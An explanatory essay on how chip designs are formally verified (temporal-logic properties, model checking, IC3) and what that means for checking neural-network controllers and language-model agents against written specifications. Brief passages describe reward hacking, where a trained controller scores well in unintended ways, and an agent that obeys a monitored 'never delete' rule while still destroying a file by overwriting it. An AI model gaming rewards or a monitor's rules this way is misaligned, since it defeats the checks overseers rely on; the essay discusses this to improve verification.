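# Hardware verification as a model for checking learned controllers against written specifications

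## How a chip is checked, and what a learned controller is

Hardware verification means establishing, before a chip is made, that its design does what its specification requires. The specification is the written statement of what the design must and must not do. Chip makers check a design in three main ways. They prove that it has certain properties, prove that two versions of it give the same outputs, and simulate it until measurements show that the tests have reached enough of the situations on an agreed list.

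We can ask of a neural network that brakes a car, as of a chip, whether it meets its specification in every case or only in the cases somebody tried. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) approach this question through formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to reason about systems. They describe a verifier as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property, which is one requirement stated precisely enough for a tool to check. The verifier determines whether the system satisfies the property and, if it does not, usually gives a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. Chip makers routinely supply all three inputs, but Seshia and colleagues argue that each is hard to supply for a system that learned its behaviour from data.

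### From specification to silicon

A divider is the block of a processor that divides one whole number by another. Its specification might require it to return a quotient and a remainder within forty clock cycles of each request, provided that the divisor is not zero. That last condition is an environment assumption, a condition on the inputs or surroundings under which the requirement has to hold. Whoever designs the logic around the divider is responsible for meeting it.

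A designer then describes the block at register-transfer level (RTL). *From Physical Devices to RTL Models* (Ecker, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes RTL in terms of registers, which store state, and transfer functions, which compute the next values from the current inputs and state. In the divider, one register might hold what remains of the dividend, another the quotient digits so far, and a third the number of steps left. At each clock tick, the logic between the registers produces their next values. The designer writes an addition as y = a + b, and a tool generates the circuitry. Ecker and colleagues give a rule of thumb that one line of RTL stands for 10 to 25 gates and 100 to 625 transistors.

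Engineers can start to prove properties at the RTL stage. For the divider, the natural property is that whenever the block signals completion, quotient times divisor plus remainder equals the dividend, and the remainder is smaller than the divisor. A model checker either proves that a property holds in every possible run, covering every legal input and every sequence of requests, or returns a run that violates it. The number of states can double with each stored bit, so large blocks can be too big for the tool to check.

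Simulation remains the dominant approach, according to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026). *BEHAVE* (2026), a paper on AI agents for hardware design, describes its two steps. Engineers first generate inputs, either by hand for scenarios they have thought of or at random within written constraints (for the divider, no zero divisors). They then check the responses, often against a reference model that computes the right answer independently. They can't test every input, because two 64-bit numbers make 2^128 possible pairs, and a simulator running a billion pairs per second would need about 10^22 years.

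Engineers list the situations they want to test, such as a divisor of one, a dividend smaller than the divisor, or a request that arrives while the block is busy. Each situation is a coverage bin, and functional coverage is the share of bins that the tests have reached. Because people write the list, they may forget some situations. Zheng and colleagues note that no single coverage metric can establish that verification is complete.

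Next, a synthesis tool turns the RTL into a netlist, which is a list of gates and the connections between them. The tool optimises the logic as it goes, so the netlist may look quite unlike what the designer wrote. Equivalence checking is the proof that the two still agree. For a higher-level model H and a lower-level implementation L, Ecker and colleagues write the claim like this:

for every x in D: obs(H, x) = obs(L, m(x))

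Here D is the set of legal inputs, m translates an input of H into the matching input of L, and obs selects the behaviour that has to agree. For the divider, D excludes zero divisors, and obs includes the quotient, the remainder and the completion signal, but not the order in which individual gates switch. Once the engineers have this proof, anything they proved about those outputs on the RTL also holds for the gates.

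Physical design gives every gate a place on the silicon and routes the wires. Static timing analysis then checks that the clock period is long enough for a signal to leave one register, pass through the logic and settle at the next register, with an allowance for uncertainty in the clock. Other tools compare the layout with the netlist and test its shapes against the factory's design rules. The earlier reasoning all depends on these physical checks because it treated every signal as a clean 0 or 1 and time as a series of ticks. Some early Intel 386 processors multiplied 32-bit numbers wrongly at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock frequency, a fault that no proof about the RTL would have exposed. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study of processor bugs, attributes the fault to a layout that left too little electrical margin.

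When the team decides that checking is complete, it signs off the design and sends the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes a small first batch, and tests on those chips may still force a redesign, as the trade publication All About Circuits explains. Tests during production look for flaws in individual chips rather than in the design. Designers prepare for these tests by linking registers into chains, called scan structures, that let a test machine load values into the chip and read out the results.

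### What a missed fault costs

An engineer who finds a mistake in the RTL edits a text file. If no one finds it before tape-out, the company may have to correct the design and pay for another round of manufacturing, called a re-spin, which delays the product. If no one finds it before the chip is sold, every copy has the mistake. Engineers call such a fault an escape, and they put considerable effort into preventing one. Zheng and colleagues cite estimates that verification takes 60 to 70% of a chip's development cost and schedule, and a 2024 industry survey in which project teams at their peak averaged over 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers.

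The best-known bug to escape checking was in the divider of Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993. The divider picked each digit of a quotient from a lookup table with 2,048 cells, and five cells that should have held a 2 held a 0. About one random division in nine billion went wrong, so a million random tests would have had roughly one chance in nine thousand of hitting the fault. Intel could not patch chips already sold. *Computers*, a Wall Street Journal report (Hill, 1995), gave an estimate of 5.5 million defective machines. In December 1994 Intel offered a new processor to any owner who wanted one, and Intel (1995) reported a charge of $475 million for replacements and unsold stock, more than two-fifths of what the company had spent on research and development that year.

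### Controller, plant and closed loop

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at the speed its driver has chosen, and slows it when the car ahead gets too close. Engineers can write such a controller by hand. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes one that receives the distance to the car ahead, the car's own speed and the chosen speed. It computes how far off the speed is on an open road, or how far off the distance is when following another car. A standard formula, the PID controller, turns that error into an acceleration. An engineer can explain each of the formula's three weights, which apply to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

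A learned controller does the same job, but its mapping from observations to actions comes from training instead of being written by a person. It is a program, usually a neural network. The cruise controller in *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying such networks, has five layers of twenty units. It observes five numbers: the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds. It outputs one number, which affects the car's acceleration. The network computes this output using about 1,800 weights and offsets, all set by training.

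Training can set those numbers in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, a reward function scores the results, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high scores more likely. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) write in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that this approach is appealing because some behaviour is hard to program directly but easy to reward. They add that a good score gives no formal guarantee about the controller. In imitation learning, the network fits recorded pairs of observation and action from a human driver or an existing controller, so it may do badly in situations missing from the recordings.

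Whatever a controller steers, control engineers call the plant. In the cruise control example the plant is the pair of cars, and six numbers describe its state: the position, speed and acceleration of each. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the plant as a function f that takes the state x and the action u at one moment and returns the state at the next:

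x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

The controller is a function π that chooses the action from the state, u(t) = π(x(t)). Putting the second equation into the first gives the closed loop:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

Controller and plant now run together, and each action changes what the controller observes next.

This matters for checking because safety requirements usually concern the plant. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), which uses the same cruise control example, requires the distance between the cars to stay at or above 10 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed, over fifty steps of a tenth of a second. At 30 metres per second, that distance is 52 metres. The requirement doesn't mention the network's output, and no single output determines whether the cars meet it. Kresse and colleagues describe a car that has not yet hit an obstacle but is already going too fast to brake in time. If its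 brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 75 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle is 60 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, a crash is already certain. The action that caused it came earlier and may have looked harmless at the time.

The same terms apply to a language model that works as an agent on a computer. Its observations are text and screen contents, its actions are commands, and the plant is the computer and any files, websites and people the commands reach.

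### Three assumptions behind hardware practice

Chip makers' methods depend on three assumptions: a design has finitely many states, the object that engineers check is the object that customers use, and somebody can write down what the design must do.

A block with n stored bits has at most 2^n states and moves between them only at a clock tick. The voltages in the circuit vary continuously, but designers make the block finite by treating one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, and by ignoring what happens between ticks as long as the timing checks pass. A learned cruise controller, by contrast, responds to speeds and distances that vary continuously, and the cars it controls pass through infinitely many states between one action and the next.

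A chip's design stays largely the same after it is checked. Equivalence checking confirms that the gates match the RTL, and the circuit is fixed after tape-out, although Intel has allowed small corrections to its processors' microcode, their built-in low-level instructions, since the Pentium Pro of 1995. A network, however, may be retrained or compressed after its check. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports that even an unchanged network can give outputs in its deployment environment that fall outside what a verifier proved in theory.

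A divider can be specified in little more than a line of arithmetic. Other hardware can be harder to specify, and Seshia and colleagues point out that good specifications are hard to produce even in fields where formal verification has succeeded. But the workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a car among pedestrians, which also has to be polite and let people pass when the local culture expects it. No tool can check that requirement until somebody defines exactly what it means.

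## Turning written requirements into checkable properties

An arbiter is the block of a chip that decides which of several units may use a shared resource, such as a memory port. Its specification might contain the sentence "every request is granted within two cycles". Engineers understand this at once, but no tool can check it until someone decides whether a grant in the same cycle as the request counts, whether one grant can answer two requests, and whether the rule applies while the chip is resetting.

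### From an English sentence to an assertion

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, facts that are true or false at each step. For the arbiter these might be req (the request wire carries a 1) and gnt (the grant wire carries a 1). LTL joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and adds operators for time. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, define four of these:

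- X p ("next") holds if p holds at the next step.
- F p ("eventually") holds if p holds now or at some later step.
- G p ("always") holds if p holds now and at every later step.
- p U q ("until") holds if q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it.

If the grant has to come one or two cycles after the request, the sentence about the arbiter becomes:

G (req → (X gnt ∨ X X gnt))

Here → means "implies" and ∨ means "or". Hardware engineers usually write the same requirement as an assertion in SystemVerilog, a language in which many of them also write RTL:

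`assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst) req |-> ##[1:2] gnt);`

At each rising clock edge, unless the chip is resetting, if req is 1, gnt must be 1 one or two cycles later. A simulator checks this assertion during every test and reports any failure, while a model checker tries to prove that it holds for all runs.

Suppose requests arrive in cycles 3 and 4 and a single grant follows in cycle 5. The assertion passes, because cycle 5 is within two cycles of both requests. If each request must receive its own grant, the assertion is too weak, and the engineer has to add a counter of unanswered requests and write a property about the counter.

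Without the deadline, the requirement would be G (req → F gnt), "every request is eventually granted". No simulation can show a violation, because the grant might still come after the test ends, but a model checker can do so by finding a loop that the arbiter could repeat forever without granting the request.

"Until" causes trouble of a different sort. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, give a robot the instruction to stay out of parking lot 2, whenever it is at street 5, until it reaches house 4. They write it like this, where ¬ means "not":

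G (street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4))

The LTL operator U ("until") requires the robot to reach house 4 eventually. A person giving the instruction may have meant only that the robot should stay out of the parking lot unless it has reached house 4, even if it never gets there. LTL's "weak until" operator expresses that reading. Both formulas are well formed, and only the speaker knows which one matches what they meant.

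### Assumptions, reference models and vacuous passes

An arbiter can keep its promise only if the units around it behave. Engineers write these environment assumptions in the same language as the assertions:

`assume property (@(posedge clk) req && !gnt |=> req);`

The assumption is that a unit whose request has not been served is still requesting one cycle later. The model checker then examines only the runs in which this assumption holds, so it proves that the property holds if the assumption does.

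An assumption that is too strong can make a proof worthless. Suppose an engineer assumes that no unit sends a request while the arbiter is busy, but this arbiter is busy when it comes out of reset and becomes idle only after serving a request. Under that assumption, no request can ever occur. The implication in the property is true at every step because its "if" part never holds, so the checker reports a proof. Engineers call this a vacuous pass. They guard against it with a second query, called a cover statement, for which the tool searches for a run where req is 1, and they know the proof was vacuous if no such run exists.

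Some requirements are easier to state as a program than as a list of properties. That program is the reference model, and the property is that the design always agrees with it. For an arbiter that must serve units in order of arrival, the model could be a simple queue. Ten assertions cover ten aspects of the design, while a reference model covers everything it computes. But it can have bugs of its own, and where the specification is ambiguous, the model contains whichever reading its programmer chose. (Coverage bins act as a second specification alongside all of these.)

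### An input-output property of a learned controller

The simplest property of a controller constrains a single decision, requiring that for every observation in some set X, the controller's action must lie in some set Y. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) calls such properties static because they leave out how the action changes the next observation.

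The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had a large lookup table of advice for every situation, and trained 45 small neural networks to replace it. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated in height. It takes in five numbers describing its own aircraft and the other one, called the intruder, and gives a score to each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

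Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, list ten properties of these networks in numbers. The third is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and coming closer. It applies whenever all of these conditions hold:

| Quantity | Condition | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | 457 to 549 metres |
| Direction of the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | within 3.4° of straight ahead |
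| Intruder's heading relative to own heading | at least 3.10 radians | within 2.4° of head-on |
| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second | 299 metres per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second | 293 metres per second |

The network must not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they checked. They left out three networks that handle cases where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would stay separated in height for at least another minute.

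The English sentence seems to cover many more situations than the table does. At these speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. An intruder straight ahead at 3,000 feet lies outside the property, so the proof does not establish what a network would advise in that case.

Two of the other properties failed, and the researchers responded differently to each. The second property requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when an intruder is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so the requirement was at fault. Under the eighth property, if the separation in height is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network must either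 repeat that advice or output "clear of conflict". The tool found an input for which the network did neither and its output differed from the lookup table's, a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations. The researchers decided to retrain that network. The lookup table served as a reference model for the eighth property, whereas for the second, people had to decide whether the network or the written property was wrong.

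### What VNN-LIB 2.0 added

Most tools for checking networks read the network from a file in the ONNX format and the property from a file in the VNN-LIB format. The VNN-LIB file describes a violation of the property. For the third ACAS Xu property, it would contain the conditions in the table and four comparisons that make the score for "clear of conflict" no higher than any other. If the tool shows that no input satisfies every condition in the file, the property holds.

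Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could refer to only one network, with one block of inputs and one block of outputs. It was also verbose. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an image classifier property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out a version that can declare several networks, or the same network more than once. This makes it possible to state requirements that compare two decisions. For the cruise controller that observes five numbers, we might want more room ahead never to lead to a lower commanded acceleration. If x and x′ are two observations that differ only in the distance to the car ahead, with the larger distance in x′, the requirement is:

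f(x′) ≥ f(x)

Only a pair of inputs can violate this property, so the query needs two copies of f. Under version 1.0, engineers merged the copies into one larger ONNX model, so the file they checked was not the file that would run. In version 2.0, they declare f twice and mark the second declaration as equal to the first, so the tool can reuse results from one copy when it analyses the other. They can also mark two networks as having the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

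The new version also lets a property refer to values computed inside the network, and it supports networks with several inputs, such as a photograph and data about it. Each input and output must have a number type. Deployed networks calculate with rounded, floating-point numbers, but many verification tools treat them as exact real numbers, and version 1.0 could not record which was meant. In version 2.0, an engineer who writes the type "real" explicitly permits exact arithmetic and accepts that the result may be wrong for the deployed network. Roy and colleagues also defined the language's grammar and meaning exactly. Version 1.0 lacked these definitions, so tools had come to accept incompatible variants of it.

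Adoption has been quick. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that every benchmark in the main track of the field's annual competition came with a version 2.0 specification, though tools fell back on version 1.0 when they did not recognise a construct. Neither version has operators for time, so a requirement that covers a whole drive or flight has to be written in another language.

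### Scoring a run with signal temporal logic

Fink and colleagues give two requirements for an industrial plant: the temperature should stabilise around 30°C, and it must never go above 60°C. Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL to such cases. Its atomic propositions compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its time operators can carry a time window. The second requirement is simply G (T ≤ 60). The first might become:

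F[0, 600] G[0, 3000] (29 ≤ T ≤ 31)

With times in seconds, this formula means that at some moment in the first ten minutes the temperature is between 29 and 31 degrees and stays there for the next fifty minutes. None of the four numbers in the formula appears in the English sentence, so somebody has to choose them. Fink and colleagues describe the procedure that recent standards recommend, in which a safety engineer states the requirement after a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into concrete limits, and a specialist in formal methods writes the formula. They often have to repeat these steps several times, partly because the professions use different vocabularies and misunderstand one another.

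STL also gives each run a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula by some margin and negative if the run violates it. For example, suppose the distance to the car ahead must always stay above 5 metres, and a run has measured distances of 9, 7 and 6 metres. The margins are 4, 2 and 1, and the score for "always" is the smallest margin, which is 1. If the last distance were 4 metres, the score would be −1. The score for "eventually" is the largest margin. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

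A score is more useful to a tester than a bare pass. A run that scores 1 came closer to failure than a run that scores 4, so a search program can keep changing the scenario in whichever direction lowers the score. But the score can mislead when a formula combines a distance with a speed, because it is then the smaller of a margin in metres and a margin in metres per second, and switching the distance to centimetres can change which margin is smaller.

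Vacuous passes can even earn high scores. The rule "whenever the gap is below 10 metres, brake at 3 metres per second squared or more" never applies in a run on an open road where the gap never falls below 30 metres. But "if p then q" is equivalent to "not p, or q", so the score at each moment is at least the gap minus 10, and the run scores 20 or more. A run in which the car braked correctly in an emergency might score only 0.5.

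### Whether anyone can write the whole requirement

Req and gnt are wires whose values an engineer can read, whereas "pedestrian" refers to something in the street. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes defining the word unambiguously as an open issue, even though networks detect pedestrians fairly well in some conditions. The white paper quotes a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and considers using "person" instead, which would include somebody in a wheelchair. Both definitions describe people, but a tool that checks a camera network needs a definition in terms of pixels. *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a toolkit for testing systems of this kind, calls a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

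The white paper treats the training data as part of the specification. A labelled photograph fixes the right answer only for that photograph, so engineers usually extend each label to a small region of similar images. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that engineers do this because nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs the network will receive in use.

Traffic laws use deliberately open-ended terms. Many American states forbid drivers to follow another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent". The cruise control requirement, a fixed distance plus a multiple of the car's speed, is one possible reading of that rule. It requires no more room on ice than on a dry road, which a court would not consider reasonable. An engineer can add terms for ice, fog, worn tyres and a trailer, but after an accident a court can still find the resulting distance unreasonable.

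The reward function used to train a controller by reinforcement learning is precise, but it does not separate acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour. Suppose a cruise controller earns one point for each step at the chosen speed and loses 100 points for a crash. A drive that holds the speed for 400 steps and ends in a crash scores 300, while one that holds it for 250 steps without a crash scores 250. Training therefore favours the drive that crashes, which no written requirement would allow. A larger penalty would reverse the order in this example, but it still would not forbid crashes. Manganaris and colleagues also warn of reward hacking, in which the system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want.

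Developers write principles for language model agents in ordinary prose, for example that the model should be honest or avoid doing harm. Parts of these principles can become checkable properties. "Never delete a file outside the project folder" is an "always" formula over commands that a monitor can read. An agent could satisfy it and still destroy a file outside the folder by overwriting it with an empty one. The engineer can forbid that too, but no list of forbidden commands is equivalent to the original principle of avoiding harm.

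Chip designers also work from incomplete specifications, and at least one fault escaped Intel's formal checks for that reason. Engineers in both fields forget cases, write ambiguous sentences and fail to think of properties. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) identifies a need for research on better methods for identifying the properties to verify and on ways of dealing with unusual situations that are hard to anticipate. Chip designers face the same problem to a lesser degree, because an arbiter meets far fewer of these situations than a car in a city does.

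Hardware verification differs in kind from checking a learned controller because engineers can formalise a missing requirement once they notice it. They can write down a missing property of an arbiter because the signals it refers to exist in the design. But they can't write "the detector must also recognise people carrying umbrellas" as a property of images, because the only signal for "person with umbrella" is the output of the network under test. Words like "reasonable" and "harm" add a second obstacle, since people settle what they mean case by case and sometimes only afterwards.

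Whether a component has a clear specification depends on its task, not on whether it was learned. A network trained to divide numbers would have the same one-line specification as a divider circuit, and the ACAS Xu networks have a complete reference in their lookup table. A pedestrian detector written by hand would be as hard to specify as a trained one. Learned components tend to lack clear specifications because, as Cordeiro and colleagues observe, people turn to machine learning when they have examples but no general algorithm. Even so, a task without an algorithm can have a clear specification. For example, the requirement that a car stay in its lane is easy to write down, even though the procedure for steering through a bend is not.

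### Partial replies and their limits

Seshia and colleagues build on that last point by proposing to leave the perception network without a specification and specify the whole system instead, for example by requiring a moving car to keep a minimum distance from any object. *VERIFAI* applies this idea in simulation. The simulator sets each pedestrian's position, so a test can compare positions without defining what a pedestrian looks like.

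This removes the hardest word from the requirement, but the result then depends on the simulated world and camera, and their errors carry over into it. A car that never moves satisfies the requirement, so engineers also have to require progress. A car that is driving slowly can violate it when somebody else drives into it from behind, so they also need environment assumptions about other road users. Seshia and colleagues suggest choosing assumptions that the car can monitor as it drives, so that it can detect when its guarantee no longer holds. The car can measure how hard the car ahead is braking, for example, but not whether a child hidden by a parked van is about to run into the road.

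Sometimes the rules conflict. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, a car may have to choose between crossing a solid line and standing still indefinitely, and a specification that requires all the rules to hold at once cannot be met. Engineers can rank the rules, with avoiding a collision above staying on the road, and both above respecting the line. A run is then acceptable if no other available run would have broken only lower-ranked rules. This is harder to check because the tool has to compare each run with the alternatives. A strict ranking can also give odd results, since the smallest breach of a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one.

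Engineers can also extract properties from recorded behaviour, which researchers call specification mining. In its simplest form, an engineer supplies a template such as "the gap always stays at or above c metres", and a program finds the largest c that fits every recording. If the smallest gaps in three drives were 12, 9 and 7 metres, the result is 7. Seshia and colleagues recommend mining for the interface of a learned component, where they think a "likely" specification may be good enough. But the result reflects what the drivers did, including any mistakes. If a fourth drive contains a gap of 6 metres, the engineer cannot tell from the data whether the driver broke the rule or the rule was wrong. Mined formulas can also be hard to judge. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) quotes one from earlier work with the condition that a coordinate stay below 1.69 between times 470 and 491.

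### Properties drafted by language models

If formulas are hard to write, a language model could draft them from the English requirements and a person could review the drafts. In 2026, several groups measured how often these drafts are right.

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 1,475 LTL formulas at random, turned each into English in four wordings, and had language models translate the English back. A tool then checked whether the original and translated formulas were satisfied by exactly the same runs. Without examples in the prompt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 got 68% right and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 63%. A few examples raised the scores to 69% and 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew longer and more deeply nested. More natural material did not help, even though random formulas are often stranger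 than anything an engineer would write. When the researchers reworded the requirements as instructions to a robot moving between coloured regions, Opus 4.7 got only 48% right.

Those errors mattered because the steps after translation almost always worked. Bayat and colleagues could automatically construct a controller for 97% of the correctly translated robot instructions that their software supported. Every one of those controllers satisfied its formula, but a controller built from a wrong formula would satisfy that formula just as reliably.

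Automatic translators produce grammatical formulas more often than correct ones. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of the formulas from a specially built translator were grammatical, but 27.8% had the intended meaning. The best of the general language models in the same test, which dated from 2024, got the meaning right 15.4% of the time. Schön and colleagues built a translator that picks answers from fixed lists of options, so every result is a valid formula. It runs on a Raspberry Pi, a computer small enough to carry on a robot. They warn that a valid formula may still mean the wrong thing, and the version that works from a fixed catalogue of questions can express only the patterns its designers anticipated. Most of this work is also less suited to controllers that deal with speeds and distances, because it concerns LTL and leaves out physical units and numerical thresholds, according to *ReasonSTL*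 (2026).

The results for hardware assertions look worse, and the test was more informative. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AssertLLM2*, gave six language models the written specifications of 83 chip designs and asked for SystemVerilog assertions. They kept the assertions that a tool could prove on a correct version of the design and tried them on twenty faulty versions, each with one planted bug. Between 78% and 95% of the output was syntactically valid, depending on the model. The proven assertions from a single attempt caught between 5% and 12% of the bugs. Merging three attempts raised the best result to 18.5%. Many assertions were true but nearly useless because they checked shallow facts such as the width of a signal.

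The models in that test date from 2025, and later ones may well do better. But the test was easier than real work in one respect, because it used a correct version of each design to filter out false assertions. This filter removed about 8 of GPT-5.2's roughly 30 valid assertions per design. A team with a new design has no correct version to use this way. *SpecAlign* (Imperial and Zheng, 2026) addresses this by having a language model judge several times whether each assertion follows from the specification, then taking a vote. If the specification is ambiguous, all the votes may rest on the same misreading.

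The remaining check is human review. Siu and colleagues tested it by showing 62 people STL specifications for a game of capture the flag and asking whether each would guarantee that the blue team won. People chose the right one of three possible answers 45% of the time. They tended to approve specifications, including bad ones, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better but were especially prone to overconfidence. Rewriting the formulas as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

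This bears on the system built by Bayat and colleagues, which translates each drafted formula back into English and asks the user to confirm it. Comparing a formula with a sentence is easier than working out whether the formula will have the desired effect, and an earlier study cited by Siu and colleagues found that people with some training translate LTL into English fairly well. A user may therefore catch a mistranslation. But Siu's participants had to spot what a specification failed to rule out, and users still face that problem when a formula faithfully translates an incomplete sentence.

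Reviewers can test a property as well as read it. A chip team can plant a bug that the property ought to catch and check whether it does, as Wu and colleagues did. A team building a cruise controller can test a drafted STL formula by scoring it on recorded drives in which the car clearly came too close. If those drives get positive scores, the formula is wrong.

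## Model checking: proving a property of a finite circuit

Once engineers have a property they trust, a model checker can try to prove that the design satisfies it in every possible run. For example, a three-bit counter might start at 0 and add 2 at each clock tick. Three bits can hold only the numbers 0 to 7, so after 6 the counter returns to 0. The property to prove is that the counter never reaches 5.

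### Reachable states and bounded search

The most direct method is to collect every state the counter can reach. The tool starts with 0, adds whatever is one tick away, and repeats:

{0} → {0, 2} → {0, 2, 4} → {0, 2, 4, 6}

Another round adds nothing, because 6 leads back to 0. The set is complete and 5 is not in it, so the property holds in every run, however long.

This method works for any finite circuit in principle. But a circuit with 300 stored bits can have 2^300 states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Researchers call this problem "state explosion", and most model checking research over the years has looked for ways around it.

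Bounded model checking avoids the problem by looking only for violations within some number of steps, k. The tool first writes one tick of the circuit as a formula. Let b2, b1 and b0 be the counter's bits, from largest to smallest. Adding 2 leaves b0 alone, flips b1, and flips b2 if b1 was 1. If T(x, x′) is the formula stating that x′ follows x in this way, the question for three steps is whether any values make this true:

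x₀ = 0 ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ T(x₂, x₃) ∧ (x₀ = 5 ∨ x₁ = 5 ∨ x₂ = 5 ∨ x₃ = 5)

Each x stands for three bits, so the formula has twelve unknowns. The tool passes it to a SAT solver, which either finds true-or-false values that satisfy a formula or proves that none exist. In this case, the solver proves that none exist. If a designer had mistakenly made the counter start at 1, the solver would have returned the run 1, 3, 5, which an engineer could replay in a simulator.

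*Bounded Model Checking* (Cimatti 2003) reports that the technique, introduced in 1999, found many errors in systems too complex for competing methods. But a three-step search proves nothing about the fourth step unless three steps are known to be enough to reach every reachable state. Three steps are enough for this counter, but a 64-bit counter that adds 2 needs about 9 × 10^18 steps to visit all its reachable states.

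### Why induction fails, and how to repair it

Induction covers runs of every length with two checks. The property must hold at the start, and whenever it holds in one state, it must hold in the next. The counter passes the first check because 0 is not 5. It fails the second because state 3 satisfies the property but leads to 5.

The counter can never read 3, but the induction step doesn't use that fact because it considers every state that satisfies the property, reachable or not. In *Understanding IC3*, Bradley calls a state like 3 a counterexample to induction.

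We can fix this by proving something stronger, that the count is always even. It is even at the start, and adding 2 to an even count gives another even count, including when 6 returns to 0. Since 5 is odd, the counter never reaches it. The set of even numbers is an inductive invariant because it contains the start state, no step leaves it, and it excludes the bad state. In larger circuits, an invariant may also contain unreachable states, as long as none of them leads to a bad one.

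A tool can sometimes prove a property without an invariant by assuming that it holds for several consecutive steps and showing that it holds at the next, a method called k-induction. Assuming three steps is not enough for the counter, because 7, 1 and 3 all satisfy the property and 5 comes next. Assuming four is enough, because the counter can only reach 5 after four steps if it starts at 5, which the assumption rules out. The 64-bit counter requires assuming 2^63 steps, whereas the invariant "the count is even" is as short and easy to check as before.

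### Decision diagrams and IC3

A binary decision diagram (BDD) stores a set of states as a flow chart of questions about single bits, always asked in the same order. The tool merges identical parts of the chart and leaves out any question whose answer makes no difference. The set {0, 2, 4} takes three questions, but {0, 2, 4, 6} takes only one, which is whether b0 equals 0. The 2^63 even values of a 64-bit counter also take only that question.

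Model checkers can compute the successors of a whole set of states by operating on its diagram, so they can collect reachable states without listing them. But some diagrams are huge. To test whether two 32-bit numbers are equal, a diagram that alternates between their bits needs 96 questions, while one that covers all of one number first needs more than four billion. No order of questions keeps the diagram small for the middle bits of a product. As Cimatti explains, available memory therefore limits the size of circuit this method can handle.

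IC3, also called property-directed reachability, tries to build an inductive invariant piece by piece. Bradley introduced it in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (2011). It keeps a series of sets F₀, F₁, F₂, …, where Fᵢ is an over-approximation of the states reachable within i steps, meaning that it contains all of those states and possibly some others.

For the counter, F₀ is {0}, and F₁ begins as every state except 5. IC3 then works as follows:

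1. It asks whether any state in F₁ leads to 5, and the solver returns 3.
2. It asks whether F₀ leads to 3. It does not, because 0 leads to 2, so the tool may remove 3 from F₁.
3. It tries to remove more than that one state. In binary, 3 is 011, so "the state is not 3" means "b2 is 1, or b1 is 0, or b0 is 0". IC3 drops parts of this statement for as long as what remains is true at the start and after a step from F₀. It ends with "b0 is 0", which removes 1, 3 and 7 together.
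4. It asks again whether any state in F₁ leads to 5, and now none does.
5. It checks whether "b0 is 0" also holds one step after F₁. It does, so F₁ and F₂ are the same set, no step leaves that set, and the proof is finished.

The third step saves most of the work. Without it, the tool would have to remove 3, then 1, then 7, one at a time, and for a 64-bit counter it would not finish in any practical amount of time.

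Bradley modelled IC3 on the way people write proofs, in which each small lemma builds on earlier ones. But some lemmas can only be proved together. Suppose x and y both start at 1, and each step replaces both with their sum. Neither "x is at least 0" nor "y is at least 1" passes the induction check alone, because the other number might be negative. The two lemmas pass when checked together. IC3 can find such pairs because it carries groups of lemmas forward from one set to the next.

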